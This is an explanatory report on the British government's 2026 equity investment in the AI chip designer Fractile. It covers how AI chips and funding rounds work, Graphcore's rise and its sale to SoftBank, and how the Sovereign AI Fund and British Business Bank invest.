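# The British state's 2026 investment in the AI chip company Fractile

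## What the government bought and the terms needed to follow it

On 11 November 2026 the UK government announced that two public investors had bought shares in Fractile, a company in London and Bristol that designs chips for running artificial intelligence (AI) models. One was the Sovereign AI Fund, the £500 million venture arm of the government's Sovereign AI unit, which supports British AI companies. The other was the British Business Bank, the state's economic development bank. They invested alongside private investors in a funding round worth more than £500 million. In the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), ministers said they wanted Britain to rely less on overseas technology for its AI computing and to keep more of the jobs, expertise and wealth that come from British inventions.

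These aims only partly overlap. Britain could add a great deal of AI computing by filling data centres with American chips, without strengthening any British chip company. Fractile could also thrive while selling all its chips to data centres abroad. One possible early customer is the American company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Stanciuc (2026), in *London’s Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had expressed interest in the chips.

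### What an AI chip does

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers called weights. To produce text, a computer turns the user's words into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds up the results, layer after layer, until it has a score for every word or piece of a word that might come next. It uses the scores to pick one, adds it to the text and starts again. If a model has 100 billion weights and uses all of them, each new word takes roughly 100 billion multiplications and as many additions. Each calculation is simple, and most don't depend on one another's results, so a machine can do many at the same time.

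An AI chip is a processor designed for the calculations in AI models. The dominant kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first developed to draw images for video games. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) explains that a GPU can perform thousands of calculations at once. It also uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. The central processor in a laptop does far fewer calculations at once but handles varied instructions better.

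AI chips are used for training and inference. Training sets the model's weights. The computer runs the model over an enormous quantity of text, compares each predicted word with the word that came next, works out how a small change in each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weights. For a leading model, this occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is the process through which AI models generate responses (Tabahriti, 2026, *UK-backed AI chip startup Fractile hits $7 billion valuation in funding round*). The trained model runs with its weights fixed, and the work recurs every time somebody asks a question.

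Training and inference place different demands on a chip, which leaves room for specialised designs. A training chip has to store intermediate results to work out corrections to the model's weights, and exchange those corrections with thousands of other chips. An inference chip needs much less of this storage and communication, but speed on a single answer matters more because a person is often waiting for it. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) describes a market moving from general-purpose GPUs towards chips for particular jobs, with inference prominent among them. Fractile designs chips for inference, on the theory that today's chips spend most of their time fetching weights from memory.

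### Why Nvidia dominates

Fractile has to sell into a market that Nvidia, a Californian company, leads by a wide margin. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. In Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's count of the AI chips cited in published research, Nvidia has about 91% of the projected total for 2026. Its share is probably higher among researchers because Google and Amazon build chips largely for their own data centres, while university labs buy or rent what is on the open market.

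Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. Evertiq's *UK chip startup Fractile raises $720 million in Series C* (2026) reports that Fractile raised $720 million in November, which equals about fifteen hours of that revenue. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75%, meaning that it kept 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of the goods. That margin gives customers a strong reason to look for another supplier, but it also gives Nvidia plenty of room to cut prices if one appears.

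The quality of Nvidia's chips explains only part of its lead. Sacra, a company-research site, puts more weight on CUDA, the software programmers use to control Nvidia's chips. Developers have spent years writing code for CUDA, and moving that code to a rival's chip takes work. Sacra also points to the scale of Nvidia's supply chain and its practice of selling processors, networking and software as one package. Epoch AI attributes 80–85% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in recent years to processors and related products, which leaves 15–20% for networking, the cables, switches and other parts that join chips into clusters.

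Besides a faster chip, a newcomer needs software that runs customers' existing models with little rewriting, a reliable manufacturer, and a complete machine to sell. Inference is the easier place to start, because a customer running one model at huge volume has to adapt only that model, and the saving recurs with every answer. Google and Amazon have shown that rival designs can win a significant share of the work, but each had its own data centres as a guaranteed first customer, which Fractile lacks. Sacra adds that AMD, Nvidia's established American competitor, is also bringing out complete systems, so buyers who want an alternative to Nvidia no longer have to take a risk on a start-up.

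### From a design to a working machine

A fabless company designs chips and pays others to manufacture them (a "fab" is a fabrication plant). Fractile and Nvidia are both fabless. A plant for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars, so only a handful of firms run one. TSMC of Taiwan is the largest manufacturer of chips for other companies.

A chip passes through these stages on its way to a user:

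1. Design. Engineers choose the chip's overall plan, describe its circuits in a specialised programming language, simulate them to find mistakes, and turn the result into a physical layout. They then send the layout to the manufacturer, a step the industry calls tape-out. A mistake that surfaces after tape-out can cost months.
2. Manufacture. The plant builds up the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon, the wafer, which holds many copies of the chip.
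3. Packaging. A factory cuts the wafer into separate chips, joins them to other parts such as memory, and mounts them on a base that carries power and signals. Fractile wants to stack memory directly on top of the processor, so a lot depends on this stage.
4. System assembly. Technicians fit the packaged chips to circuit boards, and the boards into racks with power supplies, cooling and network links.
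5. Installation. A data-centre operator connects the racks, and software engineers get customers' models running on them.

Britain is strong in the first stage and in part of the fourth. Fractile's planned Bristol site will assemble its chips into full AI systems and house a testing lab, according to Reuters' *UK chipmaker Fractile plans $136 million boost for AI chip production* (2026). Britain is weaker in the manufacturing in between. Tabahriti notes that the British semiconductor industry remains small beside those of the United States and Asia, and the UK government acknowledges in its plan that small firms struggle to get access to the most advanced plants. The government proposes to secure access to overseas facilities through partnerships rather than copy every part of the supply chain at home.

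Because Fractile is fabless, its success would make Britain less dependent on foreign chip designers but leave its dependence on foreign factories roughly unchanged. This limits what the first aim can mean. When Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds welcomed the Fractile round, he spoke of Britain's ability to "make the chips" at home, but "design the chips" would be more accurate.

### How a funding round works

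A chip company spends heavily for years before it earns anything. Fractile was founded in 2022 and plans to launch its first commercial chip in 2027. Banks rarely lend to a business with no sales, so a company in this position raises money by selling new shares to investors. Each sale is called a funding round, and the letters (Series A, Series B and so on) give the order. Fractile's November round was its Series C.

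Suppose a small company has 800,000 shares, all held by its founders and staff. Investors agree that the company is worth £40 million before they put money in. This is the pre-money valuation, and it makes each share worth £50. The company wants £10 million, so it issues 200,000 new shares at that price. It is now worth £50 million, the original £40 million plus the £10 million it raised. This is the post-money valuation. The new investors hold 200,000 of 1,000,000 shares, or 20%. Dividing the £10 million invested by the £50 million post-money valuation gives the same figure.

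Suppose a state fund put in £1 million of the £10 million. Its equity stake, or part-ownership through shares, would be 2%. This is a co-investment because the fund bought in the same round as private investors. Usually one private firm leads the round and negotiates the price, which the others accept. In *Backing British AI Startups*, its pitch to founders, the UK Sovereign AI Fund promises to match the terms of private venture investors.

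Two years later the company is doing well and raises another £50 million at a pre-money valuation of £200 million. The share price is now £200, so the company issues 250,000 new shares. The state fund buys none of them.

| Holder | Shares | After first round | After second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff | 800,000 | 80% | 64% |
| Private investors, first round | 180,000 | 18% | 14.4% |
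| State fund | 20,000 | 2% | 1.6% |
| Investors, second round | 250,000 | – | 20% |

The fall from 2% to 1.6% is called dilution. The fund still has all its shares, and their value has risen from £1 million to £4 million, but it owns a smaller part of the company and has a smaller share of the votes. To stay at 2%, it would have had to buy 2% of the new round for another £1 million. A public investor with a fixed budget faces this problem first with its most successful companies, because they raise the largest sums.

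If the company had instead done badly and investors had offered only £20 a share, raising the same £50 million would have taken 2.5 million new shares. The state fund would then have owned under 0.6% of the company, worth £400,000.

A valuation is also only a rough estimate of what a company is worth. Investors agree a price for new shares, and the valuation is that price multiplied by all the shares in existence, most of which nobody has offered to buy. The new shares often carry extra rights, such as being paid first if the company is sold at a low price, so the older shares may be worth less than the valuation implies. Stanciuc reports that Fractile's valuation rose from roughly $1 billion in May 2026 to $7 billion in November, with no product on the market at either date. Those valuations reflect investors' expectations, which change quickly in this industry.

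A small stake brings very little control. Under British company law, the biggest decisions, such as rewriting a company's constitution, need 75% of the votes cast, so a shareholder with more than a quarter can block them. A shareholder with 2% cannot block any decision unless its investment contract grants extra rights, such as a seat on the board or a veto over a sale.

### Four ways a state can support a chip company

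Buying shares is one of several options open to the state. It can give a grant, which pays part of a company's research costs, and receive neither shares nor goods in return. It can buy equity, which is a share of the company, so the taxpayer gains if the shares rise and loses if the company fails. It can purchase the company's products, or use an advance market commitment to promise to buy a product that does not exist yet if it meets a specification. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, it can also attach conditions to the sale of a company, or block the sale, if ministers see a risk to national security.

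The British government has both bought shares in Fractile and made a purchase from it. In December 2026, a month after the share purchase, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced that Fractile and two other British firms, OLIX and Lumai, would share contracts worth £146.8 million.

A government order brings in revenue without diluting existing shareholders, and it gives the company a working installation to show the next customer. Equity suits a company that needs more money than any plausible first order would bring, and it may save the founders from having to sell to a richer foreign rival. Neither stops them from selling if they want to. Only the takeover power does that directly, but it does nothing to build the company. Ministers can use it only when a buyer appears, and they need a security argument, not just regret at losing a promising company.

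### What makes a company British

Politicians on all sides talk about "British" companies, and they can mean at least three things. The most common meaning is that the company has its headquarters in Britain, as Fractile clearly does. The UK government uses this sense in its hardware plan when it warns that Britain will miss out on the economic benefit if promising firms do not keep their headquarters in the country.

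Another sense is ownership. City AM's *Fractile pledges £100m UK expansion amid AI chip push* previewed a speech in which Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was to call British ownership of foundational technology essential. Fractile meets this standard less clearly, because American investment firms led the November round, and every large round of that kind gives foreign investors part of the company, whatever the state buys alongside them.

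Fractile has promised to spend £100 million on its British operations over three years, and is also hiring in the United States and Taiwan, as Verdict reported. A company incorporated in Britain normally owes corporation tax there, but a loss-making start-up owes little or none, so for some years the Treasury will collect mainly from the wages of Fractile's British engineers. If Fractile later makes large profits, the tax Britain collects on them will depend largely on which country's subsidiary holds the patents.

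A company's headquarters, stock market listing and owners can be in different countries for decades. Arm, the Cambridge firm whose processor designs are in most of the world's phones, is the UK's most valuable company according to the government's hardware plan. Its headquarters and many of its engineers are in Britain, but its shares trade in New York, and most of them belong to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group.

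## 2016 to 2024: Graphcore's rise and its sale to SoftBank

SoftBank also owns Graphcore, a Bristol company that tried to compete with Nvidia by selling a British-designed AI chip years before Fractile existed. Investors put nearly $700 million into Graphcore and at the peak valued it at $2.8 billion. It sold very few chips and came within months of running out of money. SoftBank bought it in July 2024 for less than investors had put in. Graphcore's history matters to the Fractile investment because a government that buys shares mainly supplies money, and people who know Graphcore disagree about whether a lack of money was its problem.

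### Founding and fundraising

Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles had worked together at Icera, a chip company that Nvidia bought. In *Graphcore Co-Founder and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down*, Toon (2026) traces Graphcore's origins to a pub lunch in Bath in January 2012. The two spent two years visiting AI researchers, many of whom later invested, and two more building a team before they founded the company in 2016.

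The venture arm of Bosch, the German engineering group, led the first funding round that year. Atomico, a London firm, led the second in 2017, and Sequoia Capital of California added $50 million a few months later. Peddie's *Graphcore’s IPU doing well at SoftBank* lists Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, among the early investors. In December 2018 Microsoft, Samsung and Dell joined a $200 million round that valued Graphcore at $1.7 billion. In 2020 a Canadian pension fund led a $222 million round that raised the valuation to $2.8 billion. That made Graphcore one of Britain's most valuable private technology firms, according to UKTN's *Bristol chip firm Graphcore seeks new investment as losses widen* (2023).

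Toon puts the total at more than $600 million, while Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024) gives nearly $700 million. Either is a lot for a British start-up, and much of the money came from abroad.

Investors were paying for expected sales. Graphcore shipped its first chip to Microsoft in 2018, and in November 2019 Microsoft began offering Graphcore's chips in preview on its cloud service, Azure. According to BeBeez, Toon said in 2019 that the company would make $1 billion in revenue in 2024. Revenue was $5 million in 2021, the first full year after the $2.8 billion valuation.

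### A chip with its memory inside

Graphcore's product, which it called an intelligence processing unit (IPU), differed from a GPU mainly in where it kept its data. Computers hold most of the data they are working on in DRAM, a dense and fairly cheap memory on separate chips. A processor also has some SRAM, which sits among the circuits that do the calculations and responds much faster. SRAM takes up more space, because a standard SRAM cell needs six transistors to store one bit, while a DRAM cell needs one transistor and a capacitor. Most designers therefore include a little SRAM and rely on DRAM for the rest. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked in layers and placed beside the processor so that data can move between them quickly.

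Toon and Knowles instead put as much memory on the processor as they could fit. Their second chip, which Graphcore presented in July 2020, had 1,472 cores, or small independent processors. Each core had its own block of SRAM, for a total of about 900 megabytes. According to Graphcore's presentation slides, on the European Southern Observatory's website, each core calculated with the data in its own memory. The cores then exchanged results, and the next step began only when all of them had finished. As long as everything fit on the chip, the cores spent little time waiting for data and little energy moving it. Peddie adds that the design suited calculations with many zeros or irregular patterns, which GPUs handle inefficiently.

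Whether everything fits on the chip depends on the size of the model. ResNet-50, an image-recognition model from 2015, has about 25 million weights. At two bytes each, they take up 50 megabytes, which an IPU could hold easily. BERT-Large, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 340 million weights, which take up 680 megabytes and leave little of a chip's 900 megabytes of memory free. In May 2020, two months before Graphcore presented its second chip, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. These take up 350 gigabytes, which would have filled the SRAM of nearly 390 IPUs. Training such a model takes several times more memory, because the machine also has to store intermediate results and corrections to the weights.

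The largest system in Graphcore's slides joined 256 IPUs and had 235.5 gigabytes of on-chip memory, too little for GPT-3's weights. It also had 4,096 gigabytes of slower memory off the chips, so it could have stored the model there and moved the weights on and off the processors as needed. But moving them would have lost much of the speed that was the reason for buying an IPU. Nvidia's A100, also from 2020, had 40 gigabytes of HBM, so nine of them could hold GPT-3's weights. Graphcore released a faster IPU, the Bow, in 2022, but it had no more memory than its predecessor.

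On-chip memory was still a workable idea. Two American companies, Groq and Cerebras, later found customers for SRAM-heavy chips that run large models, and Toon argues that many of Graphcore's ideas have since appeared in GPUs. Graphcore struggled because the models behind the boom in demand for AI chips were the ones least suited to its own chip. Former employees told Sifted that the AI market had moved in the wrong direction for the company, and they also blamed its executives for poor commercial and technical decisions.

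### Software, customers and losses

An AI researcher who had worked closely with Graphcore told Turing Post that the IPU was better than Nvidia's chips in certain cases, but that Nvidia's were much easier to write software for. According to Graphcore's slides, a programmer might describe a model in about 100 lines of code, which Graphcore's software then had to turn into a graph of about a thousand operations, split into about a million smaller tasks, and use to produce a separate program for each of the 1,472 cores. If the software did this badly, or did not yet support some new technique, the customer had to wait for Graphcore's engineers to fix it. Nvidia's customers could often find a solution from another developer who had faced the same problem.

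Microsoft was Graphcore's most important customer, because a place on Azure would have made IPUs available to thousands of developers. The deal had collapsed by October 2022, according to a report in *The Times* that UKTN (2022) relayed. By then, investors had begun to write down the value of their shares, and Graphcore had announced job cuts.

A smaller customer, the Dutch cloud company HyperAI, ordered a 16-chip system in April 2022. Its chief executive complained to Data Center Dynamics that the system did not ship until August and that Graphcore had configured it wrongly, which delayed HyperAI's launch until December. According to Techzine, HyperAI later became an Nvidia partner and sued Graphcore for breach of contract. This is one side of a legal dispute. One bad delivery would not ruin a chip company, but a start-up asking customers to leave Nvidia needs its first few installations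 to go well, because later customers will ask about them.

Graphcore's accounts for 2022 show that its revenue fell 46% to $2.7 million and its pre-tax loss grew 11% to $204.6 million. The company attributed the fall in revenue to lower hardware sales to important customers, and its poor results more broadly to the economy. The economic explanation became harder to accept in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for AI chips. Endole's *Graphcore Limited*, a summary of the company's filings, implies turnover of only about £3.1 million for that year.

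Losses on this scale arise because, for each new generation, a chip company has to pay engineers for years, rewrite its software and buy test chips from the manufacturer before it sells anything. These costs are much the same whether it then sells a hundred chips or a million. Nvidia could spread them over very large sales. It spent about $7.3 billion on research and development in the financial year to January 2023, around ten times what Graphcore raised in all its years as an independent company. Toon told reporters that Graphcore had grown to 500 people and was competing with companies that had tens of thousands working on the same problem.

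Graphcore ended 2022 with $157 million in cash and short-term investments, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK’s Nvidia Rival, Graphcore, Needs Funds After Loss Widens* (2023). At that year's rate of loss, the money would have lasted about nine months. The company cut its workforce by 21% to 494 and closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea. Meta took over its AI networking team. In October 2023, Graphcore warned of "material uncertainty" over its survival unless it found new funds by May 2024, Data Center Dynamics reported.

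### The supercomputer orders

While Graphcore was looking for customers, the British government was preparing to buy many AI chips. In March 2023 ministers promised about £900 million for a very large supercomputer and for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's publicly funded supercomputers for AI research. Graphcore asked ministers to reserve part of the money for British chips.

The government put £225 million into Isambard-AI, the largest machine in the AI Research Resource (AIRR). It is at the University of Bristol, in Graphcore's home city, but runs on 5,448 Nvidia chips. A second AIRR machine, Dawn in Cambridge, uses Intel chips.

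There was a good case for choosing Nvidia. Isambard-AI serves researchers from many fields, whose code is usually written for Nvidia's chips. If the machine had used IPUs, many of them would have had to rewrite software instead of doing research. By 2023, many also wanted to work on large language models. If the aim was to give British scientists as much useful computing as possible for the money, Graphcore was a poor choice for the main machine.

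Graphcore was a more plausible choice for a smaller machine alongside the main one. If the government had reserved a tenth of the £900 million for this, the £90 million order would have been about 40 times Graphcore's 2022 revenue and would have given the company a large working system to show other buyers. It would not have made Graphcore secure, because £90 million was only about half of its 2022 loss and part of the payment would have gone on building the machine. The order might have given Graphcore enough time and credibility with investors to raise another round, but it would also have left the government responsible for a machine whose supplier could fail within a year.

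### The sale

Graphcore began looking for a buyer in February 2024, hoping for a price above £400 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. It announced the sale to SoftBank on 11 July. Neither company disclosed the price, and the press estimates vary by half:

- *EE Times*, a trade publication, put it at $400 million and the BBC at $500 million, as AnandTech (2024) noted.
- The *Telegraph* expected more than $500 million shortly before the announcement, in an article republished as Yahoo! Finance's *Japanese deal for AI champion Graphcore faces national security review*.
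- Bloomberg's sources said around $600 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).
- The *Financial Times* had a figure just above $600 million, according to Turing Post.

Toon called the $500 million figure inaccurate but did not give another. This makes the higher estimates slightly more likely, since a seller has more reason to correct a figure that is too low. Even $600 million is little more than a fifth of the 2020 valuation and less than investors had put into the company.

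Venture investors usually hold preference shares, which give them the right to get their money back first. If they had put $700 million into Graphcore and SoftBank paid $600 million, they would have recovered about 86 cents on the dollar on average, with nothing left for anyone else. Toon confirmed that employees who held ordinary shares or options would receive nothing, and said that he would receive a payout. Staff at a successful start-up often use their gains to found or fund new companies nearby, but Graphcore's sale gave Bristol no such money, at least through ordinary shares.

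The *Telegraph* reported that the government's Investment Security Unit, which screens takeovers for national security risks, was reviewing the sale and that the review was the last step before an announcement. Some people close to the talks feared a delay, according to UKTN (2024). The Cabinet Office gave UKTN no comment on the case. When the sale was announced, Toon said that the government had approved it after the security review and that the competition authority had also cleared it. Peter Kyle, who had become technology secretary less than a week earlier, backed the sale.

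By then ministers had few attractive options. A veto would have stopped the sale but provided no funding, and Graphcore had already warned that it might not survive without new money. Keeping the company independent would have required someone to invest hundreds of millions of pounds, and more later for the next chip. The government would have done better to help a year or two earlier, by placing an order or buying shares alongside private investors.

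### Graphcore under SoftBank

Graphcore kept shrinking at first after the sale, but has since grown. According to Endole, it had 342 employees in the 15 months to March 2025, 91 fewer than in 2023. Toon wrote that it had nearly 1,000 by the end of July 2026. It has opened large development centres in Austin, Texas, and Bengaluru, India, and has expanded in Taiwan, Poland, Cambridge and London. Toon also wrote that it would move into a purpose-built global headquarters in Bristol in September.

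The number of new jobs in Britain is less clear, because Toon does not break down his company-wide figure by country. SoftBank has committed to a £1 billion engineering campus in Bengaluru with 500 semiconductor jobs, according to Peddie. If Graphcore fills all of those jobs, it will have more staff in India than it had in total at the time of the sale.

SoftBank is funding this growth. On 10 April 2026 Graphcore issued one new share for $457 million, and a spokesperson confirmed that the money came from SoftBank, Digital Today reported, citing CNBC. The payment equals about two-thirds of the total Graphcore raised as an independent company. A person familiar with both firms told CNBC to expect more funding during the year.

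Turnover has risen too, from about £3.1 million in 2023 to £70.8 million in the 15 months to March 2025. Endole does not break the figure down, but the increase probably came from SoftBank starting to pay its new subsidiary for development work, not from a jump in sales to customers. According to Peddie, Graphcore's most recent commercial chip is still the Bow, from 2022. In his farewell article, Toon describes new offices and new staff but names no product from the two years since the sale.

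Peddie reports that Graphcore is developing a chip called Izanagi with Ampere, an American processor company that SoftBank also owns. The chip would combine Graphcore's technology with Ampere's server processors. According to Peddie, SoftBank aims to install it in 2026 in data centres for Stargate, the giant computing project it is building with OpenAI and others. If that happens, Graphcore will have a guaranteed buyer, which it lacked after Microsoft withdrew. British users might then get access to Graphcore's chips mainly by renting time in data centres owned by others.

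Both founders have left Graphcore. Knowles left in August 2025, and Toon stepped down as executive chair on 31 July 2026. Toon has since co-founded BlankPage Capital, a venture firm that will invest in semiconductor and AI companies, so some of the experience gained at Graphcore is going back into British start-ups.

Britain has kept Graphcore's headquarters, a large engineering team and the tax on its wages. It probably has more chip designers in work than if Graphcore had closed. It lost ownership of the company, and with it any future profit and the power to decide where the company expands. That is a serious loss for the government's aim of keeping British technology companies British. The sale made less difference to the supply of AI computing in Britain, because Graphcore was already providing very little of it.

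### Was it a shortage of money?

Toon blames a lack of capital. He told reporters at the sale that Graphcore's "missing ingredient" was scale and the level of investment, and that the money available to it was tiny compared with that of its main competitors. Later events give him some support, because the company hired again, opened new sites and started on a new chip once SoftBank, a wealthy owner, took over. Money can also improve software and customer support, two of Graphcore's weak points.

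Graphcore's decline is harder to describe as a failure of British capital in particular. The company raised nearly $700 million from British, European, American and Canadian investors, who in 2020 valued it at hundreds of times its revenue. New funding ran out in 2022 and 2023, after those investors had seen the sales figures. Investors outside Britain could also have rescued it, and they had strong reason to want a rival to Nvidia then. None did until SoftBank bought the whole company at a steep discount.

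The case that the product failed rests on what customers did. Microsoft had invested in Graphcore, received its first chips and offered them on its own cloud, but still dropped the company. Sales stayed tiny through 2023, even though a shortage of Nvidia chips should have made companies unusually willing to try alternatives. At the time of the sale, analysts at Jon Peddie Research thought Graphcore was too late to market as a product business and that SoftBank should turn it towards research. In a later article, Peddie was more favourable, calling the IPU's design sound and attributing the failure to Nvidia's software and its hold on customers.

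The evidence better supports the product explanation for how the decline began, since Graphcore had plenty of money in 2020 and 2021 and still could not turn it into sales. Lack of capital explains why the decline was so hard to reverse. Graphcore had bet on the wrong amount of memory and needed a new chip to correct the mistake, but it could not afford to wait for one. Nvidia can survive a weak generation of chips because the previous one is still selling.

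If that is right, a state investment in 2020 would mostly have added to money Graphcore already had. An investment in 2023 could have made more difference, but it would have been a very large and much riskier use of public funds. SoftBank's $457 million payment in April 2026 was worth roughly £340 million, about two-thirds of the Sovereign AI Fund.

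## 2023 to spring 2026: how the two public investors came to buy shares in technology companies

When Graphcore needed money in 2023, the British state seldom bought shares in technology companies itself. The British Business Bank had started doing so in 2020, but by October 2025 its direct purchases came to £290 million, a little over half of what private investors had put into Graphcore. The Sovereign AI Fund did not exist until 2026. In about three years, ministers moved from a chip policy based mainly on research funding and shared equipment to one in which the state also buys shares in companies it chooses.

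### From a chip strategy to a venture fund

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then three months old, published the *National semiconductor strategy* in May 2023. Ministers committed up to £200 million between 2023 and 2025, and up to £1 billion over ten years. They chose to concentrate on research, chip design and compound semiconductors rather than compete for large silicon factories. Compound semiconductors combine elements such as gallium and nitrogen instead of relying on silicon alone.

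A chip designer like Graphcore fitted these priorities well. The industry had also told DSIT that finance was one of its main problems, along with skills and the cost of equipment. But most of the promised measures dealt with equipment and skills: access to design tools and prototyping, a pilot incubator, and training for doctoral students. These could help a new company develop its first chip, but they offered little to a company like Graphcore, which already had chips on sale and was running out of money.

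The £1 billion, spread over a decade, averages £100 million a year. Computing's *UK commits £1 billion to chip development* compared the total unfavourably with $52 billion in the United States and €43 billion in the European Union. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of the American and European money was for factories, which Britain had chosen not to build.

The proposal for a state investor came from the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The Labour government elected in July 2024 commissioned Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write the plan and released it in January 2025. Clifford argued that Britain should be an "AI maker, not just an AI taker", a phrase ministers have repeated since, and proposed a unit called UK Sovereign AI, according to the law firm Wiggin. The unit's tasks would include forming joint ventures with private firms, investing in AI companies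 and helping new ones to start, according to Hogan Lovells' *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Clifford also recommended expanding public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030, which ministers accepted in their response, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan*.

Over the following year, buying shares went from being one of the new unit's tasks to its main one. Ministers previewed a fund in November 2025, according to Computer Weekly, and by January 2026 they had given the unit up to £500 million. In March, Narayan (2026) described Sovereign AI to Parliament as a government venture capital fund that would anchor important AI companies in Britain. Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, expecting the few that succeed to cover the losses on the many that fail. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched the Fund on 16 April 2026.

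### Who decides, and how much they can spend

Ministers set the Fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, but they do not normally choose the companies it invests in. Narayan (2026) explained in *Sovereign AI Fund* that an investment committee makes the vast majority of decisions on behalf of the board of British Technology Investments, a government-owned company. The board may decide exceptional cases itself. Narayan said in another answer the same day that the Fund's managing partner chairs the committee, which can approve investments up to a set limit and reports every month. Narayan did not state the limit or define an exceptional case.

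The Fund initially reported to DSIT. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished that department, which Clifford called "a big mistake". Responsibility for the Fund is now split between the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the business department also took over the Investment Security Unit, which had reviewed Graphcore's sale, and was to have stronger links to the British Business Bank. One department is therefore involved both in buying shares in British technology companies and in deciding whether foreign companies may take them over. This should make it easier to notice a sale in advance, but it could also create a conflict, because a high foreign bid would earn the state a profit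 on its shares while giving the security unit a reason to intervene.

Sovereign AI gives a range of £1 million to £10 million on its website for the Fund's investment in one company, but Boardwave (2026), a network of European software founders, gave a cap of £20 million and calculated that the Fund could back roughly 25 companies. With either limit, the Fund is built for companies in their first funding rounds. An investment of £10 million would have bought about 3% of Agon, a defence start-up valued at $450 million in its November 2026 round, but only a fraction of 1% of a company worth several billion pounds.

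The total budget is also unclear. At the launch, the government described Sovereign AI as a £500 million effort and mentioned a £282 million offer for research and development. Boardwave treats the £282 million as extra money. If it came out of the £500 million, only £218 million was left for shares.

The October 2026 Budget then gave the Fund more money, but departments give different figures for the increase. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and City AM's *Budget 2026* (2026) both put it at £60 million. A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) put it at £140 million. Sovereign AI now gives the Fund's size as more than £600 million, which fits the larger figure, since an increase of £60 million would have brought the Fund only to £560 million.

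### What the Fund looks for and what it has bought

Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) proposes building a "sovereign edge" by backing firms in a few fields, including efficient computing, where British companies could become indispensable to others. It rejects the idea that Britain should supply every part of its own AI technology. The theory is that a country with something its suppliers need is in a stronger position, even if it still imports most of its AI. A chip designer with important foreign customers would serve this purpose, whether or not many of its chips ended up in Britain.

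The Fund's first share purchase was in Callosum, a London firm founded by two Cambridge PhDs. Callosum writes software that lets different kinds of chip work together on AI tasks. If the software works well, a data centre full of Nvidia chips could add a rival's chips for the jobs they do best, without engineers having to divide the work by hand. That would lower one of the barriers Graphcore faced.

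Ineffable Intelligence came next. The former DeepMind researcher David Silver founded it to build AI that learns from its own experience. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026) lists Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company, as the third. Isomorphic is based in London, but Google's American parent company, Alphabet, set it up, so the Fund evidently does not require British ownership.

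The Fund does not insist that companies stay in Britain either. *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, says the Fund's reliance on incentives is probably the right approach, since compulsion rarely produces the best companies. A strict condition would also put off the founders with the most offers. But without one, a company can take the Fund's money and still move abroad.

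### Computing time, visas and contracts

Many of the incentives are things a private investor cannot offer. A company can receive up to a million GPU hours on the AI Research Resource, equivalent to using all of Isambard-AI, the resource's largest machine, for nearly eight days. That is useful to a start-up training a specialised model, but far too little to train a leading general one.

Six companies received computing time at the launch, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. In return, several gave the Fund a right of first refusal, which entitles it to an early chance to invest when they next raise money. The state can therefore offer time on machines it already owns, see how a company performs, and buy shares later.

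The Fund also offers visa decisions within one working day and pays for the first ten research hires from abroad. It covers legal fees for overseas start-ups that reorganise as British companies (Mishcon de Reya, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026). Part of the research money pays for "strategic assets", such as datasets and automated laboratories, that several companies can use.

A first customer may be the most valuable help for a hardware company. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes a scheme worth up to £100 million through which public bodies buy new AI products from small British companies, which keep their intellectual property. One of the first four challenges is for hardware or software that would make the AI Research Resource more efficient. In April, Boardwave reported contracts of up to £5 million each over one or two years. That could fund a young software company for some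 time, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of developing an advanced chip.

### The British Business Bank

The British Business Bank is older and much larger. The government set it up in 2014 and owns all of it. It works mainly through other institutions to improve the supply of finance to smaller businesses in every industry. An official subsidy report from March 2026, *Final report British Business Bank*, describes this as an indirect model that uses loans, guarantees and share purchases, on commercial terms where possible.

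When the Bank guarantees a loan, a commercial lender provides the money and the Bank covers part of the loss if the borrower defaults. When it invests in a venture fund, it gives money to a private firm whose partners choose which companies to invest in, so civil servants do not have to judge individual start-ups. The partners take fees and a share of any profit. In July 2026, for example, the Bank committed €65 million to a Highland Europe fund of more than €1 billion.

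The British Business Bank (2026) reports more than £25.6 billion of financial capacity, enough for £2.5 billion of new investments and loans a year plus £2.1 billion of guarantees. It must show both an economic benefit and a financial return. Its main measure of return, an adjusted annual rate over five years, was 3.9% in 2025/26, down from the 4.2% reported in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025). This figure covers both commercial investments and programmes for businesses the market neglects, and the Bank states that the commercial investments alone earned significantly more.

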